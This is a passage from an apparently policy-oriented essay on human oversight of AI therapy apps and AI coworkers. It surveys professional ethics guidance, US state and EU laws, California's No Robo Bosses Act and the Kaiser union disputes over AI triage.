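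One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly and stalled the aircraft. Much of the public blame fell on them. Elish points out that automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand, then returned control to them in an emergency. They were formally in command, but the system's design had made it hard for them to command well.

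A clinician who supervises 500 users of a counselling app could end up in the same position. If one of them dies after an alert she opened too late, the record will show her name, when the alert arrived and when she opened it, but it may leave out the 60 other alerts that were waiting and who decided that one clinician was enough.

Elish's argument seems to be an objection only to bad oversight. If the clinician had 30 users, could read what she needed and could step in at once, it would seem fair to hold her responsible for ignoring an alert. If so, a company can't make someone answerable just by putting her name on a form. But good oversight uses up much of the money that the AI was supposed to save. A nominal overseer is cheap, and the savings bank experiment suggests that customers may find her presence reassuring even if she adds little. An employer who wants both reassurance and savings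 therefore has a reason to choose the arrangement that Elish describes.

### What an overseer needs

Overseers need time to review an AI's work, and organisations can calculate how much. He et al. recommend planning review capacity alongside output, deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and tracking the code that humans no longer look at. Payroll needs similar planning. If the AI coworker prepares sixty payments five minutes before the bank's deadline, the payroll officer can still veto them, but she doesn't have time to check them.

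She also needs information that lets her judge the case herself, such as the timesheets and the pay rule, instead of only the agent's summary of them. In therapy, this need conflicts with privacy. A clinician who sees only symptom scores can tell that a patient is getting worse, but not that the AI has been encouraging her to stop eating. The fortnightly calls in the ieso study partly avoid this conflict, because the patient decides what to tell the caller. But the calls take up staff time, and they won't reveal what the patient wants to hide.

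A competent reviewer has to be able to spot the AI's mistakes, which is a different skill from doing the job well, as the case of the experienced radiologists shows. An organisation can measure this skill by planting known errors among the real cases and counting how many its reviewers catch. The result would also show whether a long run of approvals means that the AI is reliable or that reviewers aren't checking its work.

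Finally, the overseer needs the power to intervene before harm occurs, without being punished for it. An off-switch is little use to someone whose manager complains whenever she presses it. The software company measured its success by the number of accepted changes, so a reviewer who sent work back for good reasons made the company look less successful.

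## What do counselling ethics and law require of human oversight?

Licensed counsellors answer to a board that can stop them from practising, but an AI mental health provider has no licence to revoke. Leading American professional bodies therefore want a licensed person to stay responsible for therapy that involves AI, and several states now require this by law. But most of these laws control who may offer therapy and don't require a clinician to monitor the general chatbots that many people use for support.

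### A counsellor's duties

According to the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), licensed providers follow a code of ethics, have clinical training, must report potential harm to the client or others, and answer to state boards. The table covers six of a counsellor's usual duties and separates what an AI could do from what still seems to need a licensed person.

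| Duty | What an AI could do | What still seems to need a licensed person |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Deliver a tested treatment and refer people it can't treat | Judge whether the treatment suits this patient |
| Informed consent | Explain the treatment, disclose that it is an AI and record the patient's agreement | Check that a distressed patient has understood |
| Confidentiality | Store and share as little as possible, if its maker designs it that way | Decide when danger justifies telling someone |
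| Protection from serious danger | Notice warning signs, ask about them and show a crisis line | Assess the danger and arrange emergency care |
| Not abandoning a client | Reply at any hour | Find the client other care when treatment has to end |
| Working under supervision | Keep a complete record | Review the work and take responsibility for it |

Better AI could take over some of what the last column lists. The American Psychological Association says researchers have not agreed that chatbots and wellness apps have the abilities that mental health care requires, such as recognising the limits of their knowledge, reading non-verbal cues and assessing risk. An AI that acquired these abilities would still have no licence.

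Emergencies involve limits on both what an AI can do and what the law allows it to do. Cooper, Ardalan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy*, point out that clinicians may have to contact an emergency department or ambulance service and complete state-required forms, while obeying confidentiality law throughout. They think an AI couldn't do this. An AI agent might well manage the calls and paperwork, but a state can require a licensed person's signature however capable the agent becomes.

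An AI's users can be abandoned even though it is available at all hours, because its maker can withdraw it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. No professional then has a duty to find them other care. Somebody also has to supervise an AI for as long as people use it, because it can't qualify and practise under its own licence, as a trainee counsellor eventually does.

### When confidentiality and protection conflict

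If the woman with depression had told a human therapist about her suicidal thoughts, the therapist would have had to protect both her privacy and her life. The therapist would normally have kept the conversation private unless the danger was serious, and then told only the people who needed to know. The same person would have weighed both duties, after months of getting to know her.

In the counselling app, software flags the messages, the company decides who receives the alert, and a clinician who may never have met the woman decides what to do. To judge whether the danger justifies breaking confidentiality, the clinician first has to learn something she told only the app. Sharing her messages with the clinician is therefore a partial breach, even if the clinician decides nobody else needs to know.

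A clinician who reads the messages may also have to act on them. A clinic that fears blame for missed warnings could send her far more messages than she needs to see, which reduces confidentiality, or show her none, which removes the protection of her oversight. Either choice might protect the clinic better than the patient.

The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) describes a California law, SB 1119, that requires operators of companion chatbots to notify parents in certain cases if their child threatens self-harm. This could save a teenager whose parents don't know she is in danger. But an alert could also go to a parent the child is afraid of, and the American Psychological Association warns that some young people, particularly those in unsafe homes, have no other private outlet.

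### What professional bodies recommend

In their advice, professional bodies distinguish between clinicians who use AI and AI that treats people directly. They broadly accept clinicians' use of AI, as long as the clinician checks the output and remains responsible.

The American Psychological Association published ethical guidance for psychologists who use AI in June 2025, according to Blueprint's *ACA and APA Guidance for the Use of AI for Therapists* (2025). Cooper and colleagues write that, under this guidance, a sophisticated tool needs at least as much human oversight as a simple one. Their own report comes from a work group of the association's psychotherapy division and isn't official policy. In it, they go further and argue that a system that produces a diagnosis or a risk rating without a human in the loop isn't working as a clinical tool.

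Cooper and colleagues advise psychologists to reason through a case before consulting an AI, check its output, protect confidential data, and review any AI-assisted notes before filing them. Reasoning first matters because a psychologist can't notice that an AI has left something out unless she already knows what should be there. Training may not be enough to prevent missed errors. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues in which doctors who had taken an AI literacy course still accepted subtly wrong recommendations. Cooper and colleagues also acknowledge that oversight adds to clinicians' workload.

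The American Counseling Association (2024) warned consumers not to use AI as a substitute for a human counsellor, though it saw promise in AI as a support tool. The American Psychological Association's November 2025 advisory likewise accepts chatbots and wellness apps as a possible addition to continuing therapy, but not as a replacement. It also recommends that patients tell their therapists which tools they use, and that therapists ask. *The AI Therapy Crisis* (Pennic, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the American Medical Association urged members of Congress to set strict limits on mental health chatbots.

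The American Psychological Association wants outside experts to audit mental health products before release. Afterwards, it wants people to keep checking a representative sample of conversations, but it doesn't expect a clinician to read every one. It calls sampling the only scalable way to monitor widespread risks. Sampling can reveal common faults, but it will usually miss a particular person in danger. If staff at the invented app read a random 1% of its 100,000 weekly conversations, they would see about two of the 200 dangerous ones. This is presumably why the association also wants apps to detect crises and connect people to human services.

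Cooper and colleagues don't expect better technology to remove the need for a human. Their main reason is that a model, unlike a psychologist, has nothing to lose if therapy goes badly, however much the patient tells it. Earp and colleagues made a similar point about AI and authority. This argument is a good reason to hold a person responsible for therapy, but it doesn't show that patients can't benefit from an AI, since people benefit from self-help books, which have nothing to lose either.

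### Illinois, Nevada and Utah

In 2025, the US states of Illinois and Nevada passed laws restricting AI therapy, and Utah passed one allowing it under conditions. The table draws on the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) and the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025).

| | Illinois | Nevada | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
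| AI that treats people directly | Bans it unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy | Bans systems that makers specifically program for mental health care | Allows it, with duties on disclosure, advertising and privacy |
| Clinicians who use AI | Allows administration, record-keeping and, after review, treatment recommendations | Allows administration only, including notes that the clinician has checked | Sets no separate rules |
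| General chatbots | Exempts self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy | Forbids makers to claim that they provide care | Covers them if a reasonable person would expect help with a mental health condition |
| Maximum fine per violation | $10,000 | $15,000 | $2,500 |

The Illinois act is stricter than a requirement for human oversight. A licensed professional may not let an AI "directly interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication", even if the professional supervises it. A therapist who gave her patients an app like Therabot and read every message would probably break the law, but the same patients could talk to ChatGPT between sessions without her knowledge. The act therefore seems to prevent the kind of supervised combination of therapist and AI that the American Psychological Association accepts, but not the unsupervised one.

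Illinois also defines consent strictly. Before a therapist uses AI on a recorded or transcribed session, the patient must receive a written explanation of the AI's purpose and specifically agree to its use. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count, and the patient can withdraw consent. Under this rule, Molly Quinn's therapist could not have started the AI note-taker while Quinn was still deciding. A similar rule for crisis alerts would be harder to apply, because a patient might withdraw consent when an alert could save her.

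Nevada forbids clinicians to use AI in direct patient care, except for administrative help. A therapist may use AI to organise her session notes, but not to suggest her next question. In the framework for automation in psychotherapy, the law rules out Category C as well as Category D.

The Utah act encourages clinicians to help design a chatbot but doesn't require them to supervise its conversations. Suppliers can get a defence against certain actions under the state's licensing law if they file a safety policy and follow it. The policy must describe how they involve licensed therapists in development and review, respond immediately to acute danger, and test that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human.

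Utah's privacy rules could complicate the night-time conversation. A supplier may not share a user's messages or identifiable health information with third parties, with a few exceptions. One lets the supplier give health information to a health care provider who requests it, if the user consents. Another covers contractors who help run the chatbot. Neither mentions emergencies. An app could be sure of complying if its own contracted staff handled crises, but sending the woman's messages to her usual doctor without her consent looks much riskier, unless another law permits it.

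### New state laws in 2026

Five more states restricted AI therapy in 2026, mostly through their power to license mental health professionals, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026).

| State | Main rule | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont | AI may not deliver mental health services independently | 17 June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Nobody may develop or deploy AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional | 1 July 2026 |
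| Maine | Offering AI therapy without a licensed professional is an unfair trade practice | 29 July 2026 |
| Colorado | AI may not provide therapy independently | 12 August 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Only licensed professionals may conduct therapy, and they can't leave therapeutic decisions to AI | 1 January 2027 |

Tennessee's rule is the narrowest because it covers only claims about what an AI is. Idaho has a similar law, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Vermont allows for research by exempting services that an ethics review board has approved, Digital Health Insights reports. The Illinois act has no such explicit exemption, which could discourage a university there from repeating the Therabot trial.

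Becker's Behavioral Health calls the Colorado law a ban on AI therapy chatbots, but the National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* says companies may still offer mental health chatbots in the state if they don't present them as therapists. It also says health plans may not pay for AI psychotherapy.

California nearly banned companies from offering psychotherapy through chatbots. The bill, SB 903, would also have limited clinicians' reliance on AI. It passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Opponents complained that clinicians would have to keep approving even routine AI activity. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026 as too broad, but invited a narrower version.

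He did sign AB 1979, which requires licensed providers to keep their independent professional judgement when AI informs care, as Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) explains. The National Law Review adds that health facilities, with limited exceptions, may not use AI to perform a licensed professional's functions independently. A Californian hospital therefore can't simply replace its therapists with an app. This rule doesn't seem to apply to a company that sells the same app directly to the public.

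### General chatbots

Laws about therapists give little protection to people who confide in a general chatbot that isn't presented as a therapist. Nevada's ban on AI therapy covers only systems "specifically programmed" to provide care. Illinois defines therapy broadly, including services that "improve" a person's mental health, but it exempts self-help materials that aren't presented as therapy. The Daily Herald reports doubts about whether a website disclaimer will be enough to comply. Illinois will rely on complaints to enforce its law, so it may never hear about a chatbot whose users are satisfied.

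Utah's test could apply more broadly, because it depends partly on what a reasonable person would believe. The chatbot must also hold conversations similar to those between a patient and a therapist. ChatGPT might meet both conditions when someone uses it for help with depression, even though its maker sells it for general use. Until a court or regulator decides, it's unclear whether the act covers ChatGPT.

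Laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user, deal more directly with danger. California's SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, requires companies to have a protocol for preventing self-harm content and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, according to the Associated Press' *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids’ access to AI chatbots* (2025). The law also bars chatbots from posing as health professionals and makes companies report their crisis alerts to the state's health department, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom vetoes AI child protection bill amid tech industry opposition* (2025). These duties give companies more responsibility but don't add professional oversight, because none of them requires a clinician to read a conversation.

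Whether such a law covers a general chatbot depends on its definitions, which vary widely between states. Lawmakers named SB 1119 after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI publicly supported the bill. This suggests lawmakers had at least some general chatbots in mind. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. It also listed three federal bills. One had passed the House of Representatives, but none had become law.

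### Medical device rules

Whether the FDA's device rules apply to a product depends mainly on what its maker says it is for, so they cover a chatbot sold to treat depression but generally not a very similar one sold as a wellness app. The National Law Review mentions that the federal government has announced a pilot programme with an AI device, so federal policy isn't simply moving towards a ban.

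This approach gives companies a reason to be vague about what their products are for. A company that says its product is meant to treat an illness has to satisfy the FDA and may break state law in Illinois or Nevada. One that promises only companionship faces fewer rules, even if its users have the same illness. The American Psychological Association wants regulators to consider how people actually use these products, and suggests that the FDA may need to share the work with other agencies. For now, federal device rules don't require a clinician to oversee a general chatbot's conversations with people who confide in it.

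### The case for requiring a licensed professional

Barbara Hernandez, an Illinois state representative, compared AI therapy to having stomach pain diagnosed by someone pretending to be a doctor, or by a chatbot imitating one (Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez backs AI healthcare reform bill* (2025)). Her comparison is a good argument against deception, but a weaker one against an app that clearly tells its users it is an AI, as Utah requires.

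A better reason to restrict even honest apps is that patients can't easily judge therapy. A patient can know she is talking to an AI without knowing that its comforting advice is making her worse. Licensing protects her by requiring therapists to be trained and giving her somewhere to complain. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products* also cites clinicians' concerns that chatbots recommend the wrong treatment, encourage over-reliance, and miss cues such as tone and eye contact.

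Some of the supporters also have an interest in limiting competition. Therapists' associations and a health workers' union sponsored SB 903. NASW-NV's *AI regulation in Nevada*, a statement from the state's social workers, says they "led the charge" for the Nevada law and lists the integrity of licensed professionals among the things AI threatened. These groups may be right about the risks, but their support isn't independent evidence that a ban is necessary.

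### The objection about access

Padilla's office also reports that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. This is an argument against requiring a licensed therapist, since the requirement doesn't give these people access to one. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada may be denying its residents "a new form of safe and effective treatment".

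That argument holds only if the treatment is safe and effective. The American Psychological Association says that even apps built for mental health lack large, high-quality trials, and it calls putting unregulated chatbots ahead of investment in human care "an abdication of our responsibility". But more funding for therapists won't help someone who needs care tonight. Nevada's law requires the state to publish information about free and low-cost services and about using AI for mental health, which is useful but doesn't make more appointments available.

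Both sides appeal to fairness. Cooper and colleagues note that racial and ethnic minorities in the US have more unmet need for care, and cite a study in which Black young people used AI for their mental health five times as often as white young people. AI could narrow that gap. The American Psychological Association fears that people in poor or rural areas are more likely to become dependent on a chatbot because it may be their main source of support. Both claims can be true, because the quality of a system matters most to people who have no alternative.

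A ban on AI therapists may not reduce the use of AI for therapy. *Illinois follows Nevada prohibiting certain uses of chatbots* objects that the bans also cover systems that follow accepted clinical practice. If those systems disappear, their users may turn to general chatbots, which have little or no evidence behind them according to the American Psychological Association. Supporters of the bans could answer that the label "AI therapist" attracts some people who would otherwise look for a human therapist, and that laws on companion chatbots can make the alternatives safer. We don't know how many people would switch to general chatbots and how many to human therapists.

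The right safety standard depends on what care a user could otherwise get. Utah's defence requires a chatbot to pose no greater risk than a licensed therapist. That standard makes sense for someone who could see a therapist, but it could exclude an app that is slightly riskier than a therapist and much better than no care. If states compared apps with no care, a mediocre app could pass, and insurers might offer it in place of a human. Colorado's ban on health plans paying for AI psychotherapy prevents this, but a patient who can find only an AI has to pay for it herself.

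## What do workplace ethics and law require of human oversight?

The human who controls an AI coworker may be a manager or whoever configured it, so the people who work with the AI can lose control even when the employer keeps a human in charge. New laws mostly require human oversight when an employer uses AI to judge workers, especially when it wants to fire them. These laws barely cover AI that works beside people, so workers in that situation depend mainly on their profession's rules and what their unions can negotiate, neither of which reliably gives them the final say.

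### Worker, manager and employer

Suppose the company lets its payroll agent send any correction under $300 without asking. All sixty night-shift supplements fall below the limit, so the agent pays them and the payroll officer finds out from the log. She has lost control to the agent, because she used to be able to hold such payments back. Her employer still has complete control of the agent, since it chose the limit, can change it at any time and can read everything the agent does.

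If the $300 limit also applies to the head of payroll, both she and the officer lose control. The company could still truthfully tell its staff that humans control the agent.

The limit may still be a good idea, because sixty people get their money sooner. But an officer who objects to it is objecting to her employer's decision rather than to the software. A better off-switch wouldn't help her if company policy forbade her to use it.

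Some nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health insurer that also runs hospitals and clinics, describe a similar loss. In *Kaiser nurses say AI, workplace surveillance are making their jobs and patient care worse*, Johnson (2026) reports that nurses who answer advice and triage calls see a growing threat to their duty of care. Surveillance gives managers more control over nurses but doesn't change the employer's control over the software.

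### Answering for the work

A professional who signs off work is responsible for it, even if someone else prepared it. The American Bar Association applied this principle to AI in Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024. The opinion lets lawyers use generative AI for drafts and analysis, but they may not rely on it alone for tasks that need professional judgement. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. For instance, a lawyer who has an AI summarise a large set of contracts may not need to read them all if she has already tested its summaries on a smaller set and found them accurate.

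The opinion is only advice, because the states regulate lawyers. California has since passed a law banning lawyers from handing core work entirely to AI, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026).

The payroll officer could follow the lawyers' approach by checking every correction for a month and then only the unusual ones. But her signature is a check on the agent only if she can refuse to sign. If the agent sends payments in her name that she never saw, she may be blamed for something she had no control over.

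Employers are responsible for the decisions they delegate. The company chose the AI agent, set its limits and decided how much time to give the officer for checking its work. The company would be responsible if it gave the job to an untrained clerk, and it has even less excuse with software, which can't share the responsibility.

The people affected by the decisions have a claim to be told that an AI is involved, since they can't object to something they don't know about. Employers should consult them because they know things that the agent's records may leave out, such as which of the sixty employees swapped shifts. They also need a way to contest a result with someone who can change it. None of this requires giving every worker a veto, since an employee can have a fair chance to dispute her own pay without having the right to approve everyone else's.

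### California's law on firing by AI

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. He had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025, objecting that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). That bill would also have covered hiring, promotions, job assignments and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

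The act reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire an employee. An employer that relies *primarily* on one must have a human corroborate the decision, and can't use the system's output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and whom she can contact. She can then ask for a description of her data that the system used.

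California's "No Robo Bosses Act" lets the human reviewer corroborate a decision with the same data that produced the output. This is a weaker check than the one described in TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), which claims that the human must supply their own evidence.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of an AI that reads an employee's timecards and reports chronic absenteeism, when her personnel file shows that she was on protected leave. A reviewer will catch the mistake by opening the file, but may confirm it after only rereading the timecards, which show the same absences.

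An employee may also struggle to discover that she had these rights. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* points out that the act doesn't define "primarily relies". The employer first judges for itself whether it primarily relied on the system, and if it decides that it didn't, it doesn't have to notify her. The act helps her more in court, where, once someone shows that the employer used such a system to discipline her, the employer must prove that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the act's rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, though public authorities can also seek punitive damages.

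The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, said AI must remain "a tool controlled by humans", according to ITPro. Under his act, the human reviewer works for the employer and could be the same manager who wanted to fire the employee. The act therefore protects workers from unchecked software but gives them no control over the decision. The California Federation of Labor Unions evidently thought this protection worthwhile, since the California Legislature's *SB 947* (2026) lists the federation as the bill's source.

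### The European rules

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act covers more employment decisions than California's law. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is meant to recruit people, decide on their promotion or dismissal, monitor and evaluate their performance, or allocate tasks based on their behaviour or traits.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

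These articles require that a human be able to override the system, but not that a human make each decision, so an arrangement with a human on the loop could comply. They require employers to inform workers but not to get their agreement. They don't apply yet, because the EU has postponed the duties for employment systems to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

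The EU's 2024 directive on platform work is stricter, but it covers only people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, give them the authority to override decisions, and protect them from dismissal or other punishment for using it. Workers can ask for an explanation from a human and request a review, and the platform normally has two weeks to reply.

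| Law | Status in October 2026 | Decisions covered | What a human must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 947 | Signed, in effect from 1 July 2027 | Discipline and dismissal | Corroborate the output if the employer relied primarily on it |
| EU AI Act, employment systems | In force, but these duties start on 2 December 2027 | Hiring, promotion, dismissal, evaluation and some allocation of tasks | Oversee the system, with the power to override or stop it |
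| EU platform work directive | Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law | Automated decisions about platform workers | Decide on suspensions and account closures, and review contested decisions |

California's act protects employees who use their rights, but unlike the platform directive, it has no rule protecting reviewers who reject the system's output.

### AI that works beside people

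These laws would do little for the payroll officer. The agent isn't judging her, and the California act's human review duties apply only to discipline and dismissal. Employers also must not use automated systems to break labour law, so the company couldn't use the agent to underpay its night staff, but underpaying them would be illegal without the agent too.

The agent probably doesn't fall under the EU's list of high-risk uses either, because it calculates what employees are already owed and doesn't decide their terms. If the sixty employees were delivery riders and an algorithm refused to pay them for their work, the platform would have to give them written reasons. The directive doesn't give ordinary employees this right.

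The same agent could fall under both sets of rules if the company used it to evaluate the officer. Its log records how quickly she approves corrections and how often she makes mistakes. If the company turned that log into a score for her evaluation, the agent would become partly an AI manager. This use would probably count as high-risk in the EU. California's human review rules would apply if the company relied primarily on the score to discipline her. National Law Review expects the act to cover productivity scores and attendance analytics for similar reasons.

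From January 2027, California will also bar employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotional states, with an exception for safety. Employers will have to disclose in certain layoff notices which jobs and functions they are automating. California workers therefore get some protection when employers use software to rate, monitor or replace them, but much less when they have to work alongside it.

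In the EU, a 2002 directive helps fill this gap by requiring larger employers to inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to substantially change how they organise work. Using an AI agent to do much of a payroll team's job could be such a change. The employer would have to listen to the staff's objections but could still go ahead.

Licensed professionals have stronger protection. AB 1979, California's law on clinicians' judgement, covers AI that works beside a nurse or therapist, while SB 947 mostly doesn't cover such AI. A payroll officer has no licence, so she can't use a rule like this to insist on checking an AI agent's work.

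Lawmakers have some reason to leave this gap. A law requiring human approval of everything an AI coworker does would cover spelling corrections as well as payments, a burden similar to the one Newsom objected to in 2025. Lawmakers could instead require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, but they would have to define those actions across thousands of jobs. A union contract can define them more easily because it covers one employer.

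### What unions and employers have agreed

Kaiser and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of Kaiser's nurses, technicians and other staff, negotiated one of the most detailed agreements on AI at work. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes the talks, which the three researchers observed. A group from both sides spent more than 150 hours on AI. The researchers call the agreement a "landmark", though Kochan wasn't a completely detached observer, because he had earlier presented both sides with a framework for involving workers.

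The unions and managers agreed that humans must keep the authority to make decisions, but they differed on what this meant in practice, and most of all on when to involve workers. The unions wanted workers involved from the start, when someone defines the problem an AI is supposed to solve. Managers doubted that this was feasible, because some plans are confidential and many parts of Kaiser make their own decisions about technology. The managers' concern is reasonable, but workers who first see a system when it is ready to install can change only its details.

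*AI and Technology*, the negotiators' text of 22 August 2025 by Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, requires AI to complement clinical judgement with "human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate". It doesn't define when this is appropriate or require a human decision-maker. Kaiser must tell the union about new AI for monitoring productivity or performance, but any dispute about this must go through local contracts.

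A task force with five members from each side will discuss large AI projects and recommend how to carry them out, but it has no veto. Kaiser also has more than 3,500 teams of frontline staff and managers that work to improve their own departments, and the agreement encourages them to propose uses for AI. Workers therefore gain influence over the tools they get, but not the final say. Alliance members ratified 52 new local contracts in April 2026 (Kaiser Permanente, 2026).

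Kaiser's therapists in Southern California belong to another union, the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW), and got a different promise. NUHW's *Kaiser Mental Health Professionals Vote to Ratify Four-Year Contract* (2025) reports that they ratified their contract in May 2025 after a strike. The contract commits Kaiser to the position that the purpose of new technology, including AI, "is not to replace but to assist" staff. NUHW's *Kaiser Psych-Social Chapter Collective Bargaining Agreement* (2026) runs until 30 September 2028.

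This clause protects jobs more than human control over decisions. Kaiser could keep every therapist and still let software choose which patients they see. The Alliance's text does more to keep humans able to intervene but less to protect their jobs. A union that wants a human decision-maker would have to specify which decisions a person must make, who that person is, and whether they can overrule the AI without being punished.

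Kaiser refused to give its Northern California therapists the same promise. When the therapists asked whether this meant layoffs were coming, managers replied that they wanted "flexibility", according to NUHW's *2400 Kaiser mental health therapists to strike on Wednesday March 18* (2026). In a September 2025 message to these therapists about the whole contract, Kaiser Permanente (2025) argued that it needed "greater operational flexibility" so patients could get care at the right time.

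An employer can have good reason to want flexibility, since nobody knows what AI will do well in 2028 and a four-year contract is hard to change. But Kaiser's flexibility leaves its therapists uncertain. In a fact sheet, NUHW (2026) complains that Kaiser offered them only an AI committee, and that Kaiser could ignore the committee's recommendations and reject the union's choice of members.

### Triage at Kaiser

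In the Northern California dispute, the workers who want control are also responsible for patients. On 18 March 2026, about 2,400 mental health professionals went on strike for one day over concerns that Kaiser was replacing therapists with AI. AP's *2,400 Kaiser mental health professionals strike in Northern California over AI concerns* (2026) reports that Kaiser called this false and said it wasn't using AI for therapy. Nearly half of Kaiser's behavioural health workers in the region were uncomfortable with AI tools, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kaiser workers launch war against AI* (2026).

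The disagreement is mainly about triage, the first assessment of what care a patient needs and how urgently. NUHW says that licensed therapists used to do this by talking to patients, but that now most patients answer yes-or-no questions, and then telephone operators and AI decide what happens next. In a complaint to regulators on 20 July, NUHW (2026) called the system "fully autonomous".

Kaiser denies that the tool diagnoses patients or makes clinical decisions, and says licensed professionals still do both. It told CBS News that the tool is one of several ways to get care and that therapists and NUHW representatives helped develop it. Every screen shows a phone number for reaching a live person. But at a San Francisco hearing, therapist Ilana Marcucci-Morris said the tool produced a treatment plan and recommendation in under two seconds (CBS News' *Kaiser mental health workers bring contract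 fight over AI to San Francisco*).

Both accounts could be largely true. A clinician may make every decision that Kaiser calls clinical, while software sorts the patients before any clinician sees them. The dispute then depends on whether sorting is itself a clinical decision. For a patient it surely can be, because if a questionnaire fails to detect that she is manic and she gets a routine appointment, the delay could harm her as much as a wrong diagnosis would.

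California law requires licensed professionals to make medical decisions and bars software from replacing their judgement. The state regulator, the Department of Managed Health Care, is investigating the union's complaint, according to Piedmont Exedra. The questionnaire could replace a therapist's assessment whether it uses advanced AI or a few fixed rules, so the difference matters little here.

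Therapists can't fully oversee triage by correcting mistakes afterwards. They can help a patient who arrives in the wrong programme, but they never meet those who give up or whom the system sends elsewhere. The telephone number is also a limited safeguard, because a patient who calls it to avoid the software may reach an operator without clinical training.

The evidence of harm so far comes mostly from Kaiser's staff. *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients* (Romeo, 2026) describes a triage clinician whose team shrank from nine people to three in just over three years, while some of the work moved to automated tools. Up to a third of her calls in a typical day now come from patients who have struggled to get suitable care. The tools could be the cause, but the smaller team would probably make care harder to get whatever software Kaiser used.

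The union wants to protect its members' jobs, and Kaiser wants to serve more patients with the staff it has, so neither side is a neutral judge of the tool. Keeping therapists in control serves patients' interests only in part. A licensed therapist would probably notice signs that don't show up in questionnaire answers. But if Kaiser had too few therapists to call everyone promptly, requiring a therapist for each first assessment could lengthen the wait. Some patients would also rather type their answers than tell a stranger. The regulator could compare how many urgent cases each method misses and how long patients wait.

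On 1 September 2026, San Francisco's supervisors adopted a resolution urging Kaiser to limit its use of AI in mental health care (Gokhale, 2026, *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI*). Kaiser is the largest health insurer for the city's employees, according to KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health*, so the supervisors have some influence as a customer, but the resolution isn't binding.

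KALW's *SF Supervisors push back on Kaiser’s use of AI* (2026) reports that the resolution opposed contract proposals that would let Kaiser outsource care, exclude therapists from clinical decision-making and refer more patients to AI-based therapy platforms. The two sides had been negotiating for more than a year and hadn't scheduled their next meeting. If they sign a contract without the promise that AI will only assist, that promise will cover Kaiser's therapists in the south but not in the north. Researchers could then compare the two regions by how much triage their therapists still do.

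## How should these preferences shape deployment and AI behaviour?

Laws and union contracts leave most decisions about AI therapists and coworkers to the companies that build and deploy them. These companies should give a person's preference about control the most weight when she bears the risk herself, and less when others would bear it or when she misunderstands what a human overseer does. The best policy seems to be to guarantee everyone a small, fixed minimum of protection and let users decide how much more they want.

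### The argument for following preferences

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. People may set the terms on which others help them.
2. Someone accepts those terms freely only if she could realistically have chosen something else.
3. People avoid or abandon systems whose terms they dislike.
4. So companies should offer AI on the terms people want, including a human with the final say if they want one.

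People have a strong claim to set the terms of their own therapy. A competent adult can refuse a treatment that would help her without giving a reason, but that right doesn't oblige a clinic to provide whatever she would prefer. A payroll officer whose AI coworker corrects pay records has a weaker claim to control, because the work is done for her employer and the employees waiting to be paid. Her best argument is that she may be held responsible for the result.

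People often lack real options, as did those in Vecchione and colleagues' study who couldn't afford a therapist. An app company can't give all of them a therapist, but it can let them choose an app with or without human review, at the same price.

The premise that people avoid systems they dislike is the weakest of the three. Most people say they want a clinician involved, yet many confide in chatbots without one. A company should perhaps worry more about users who keep using its system but confide less in it.

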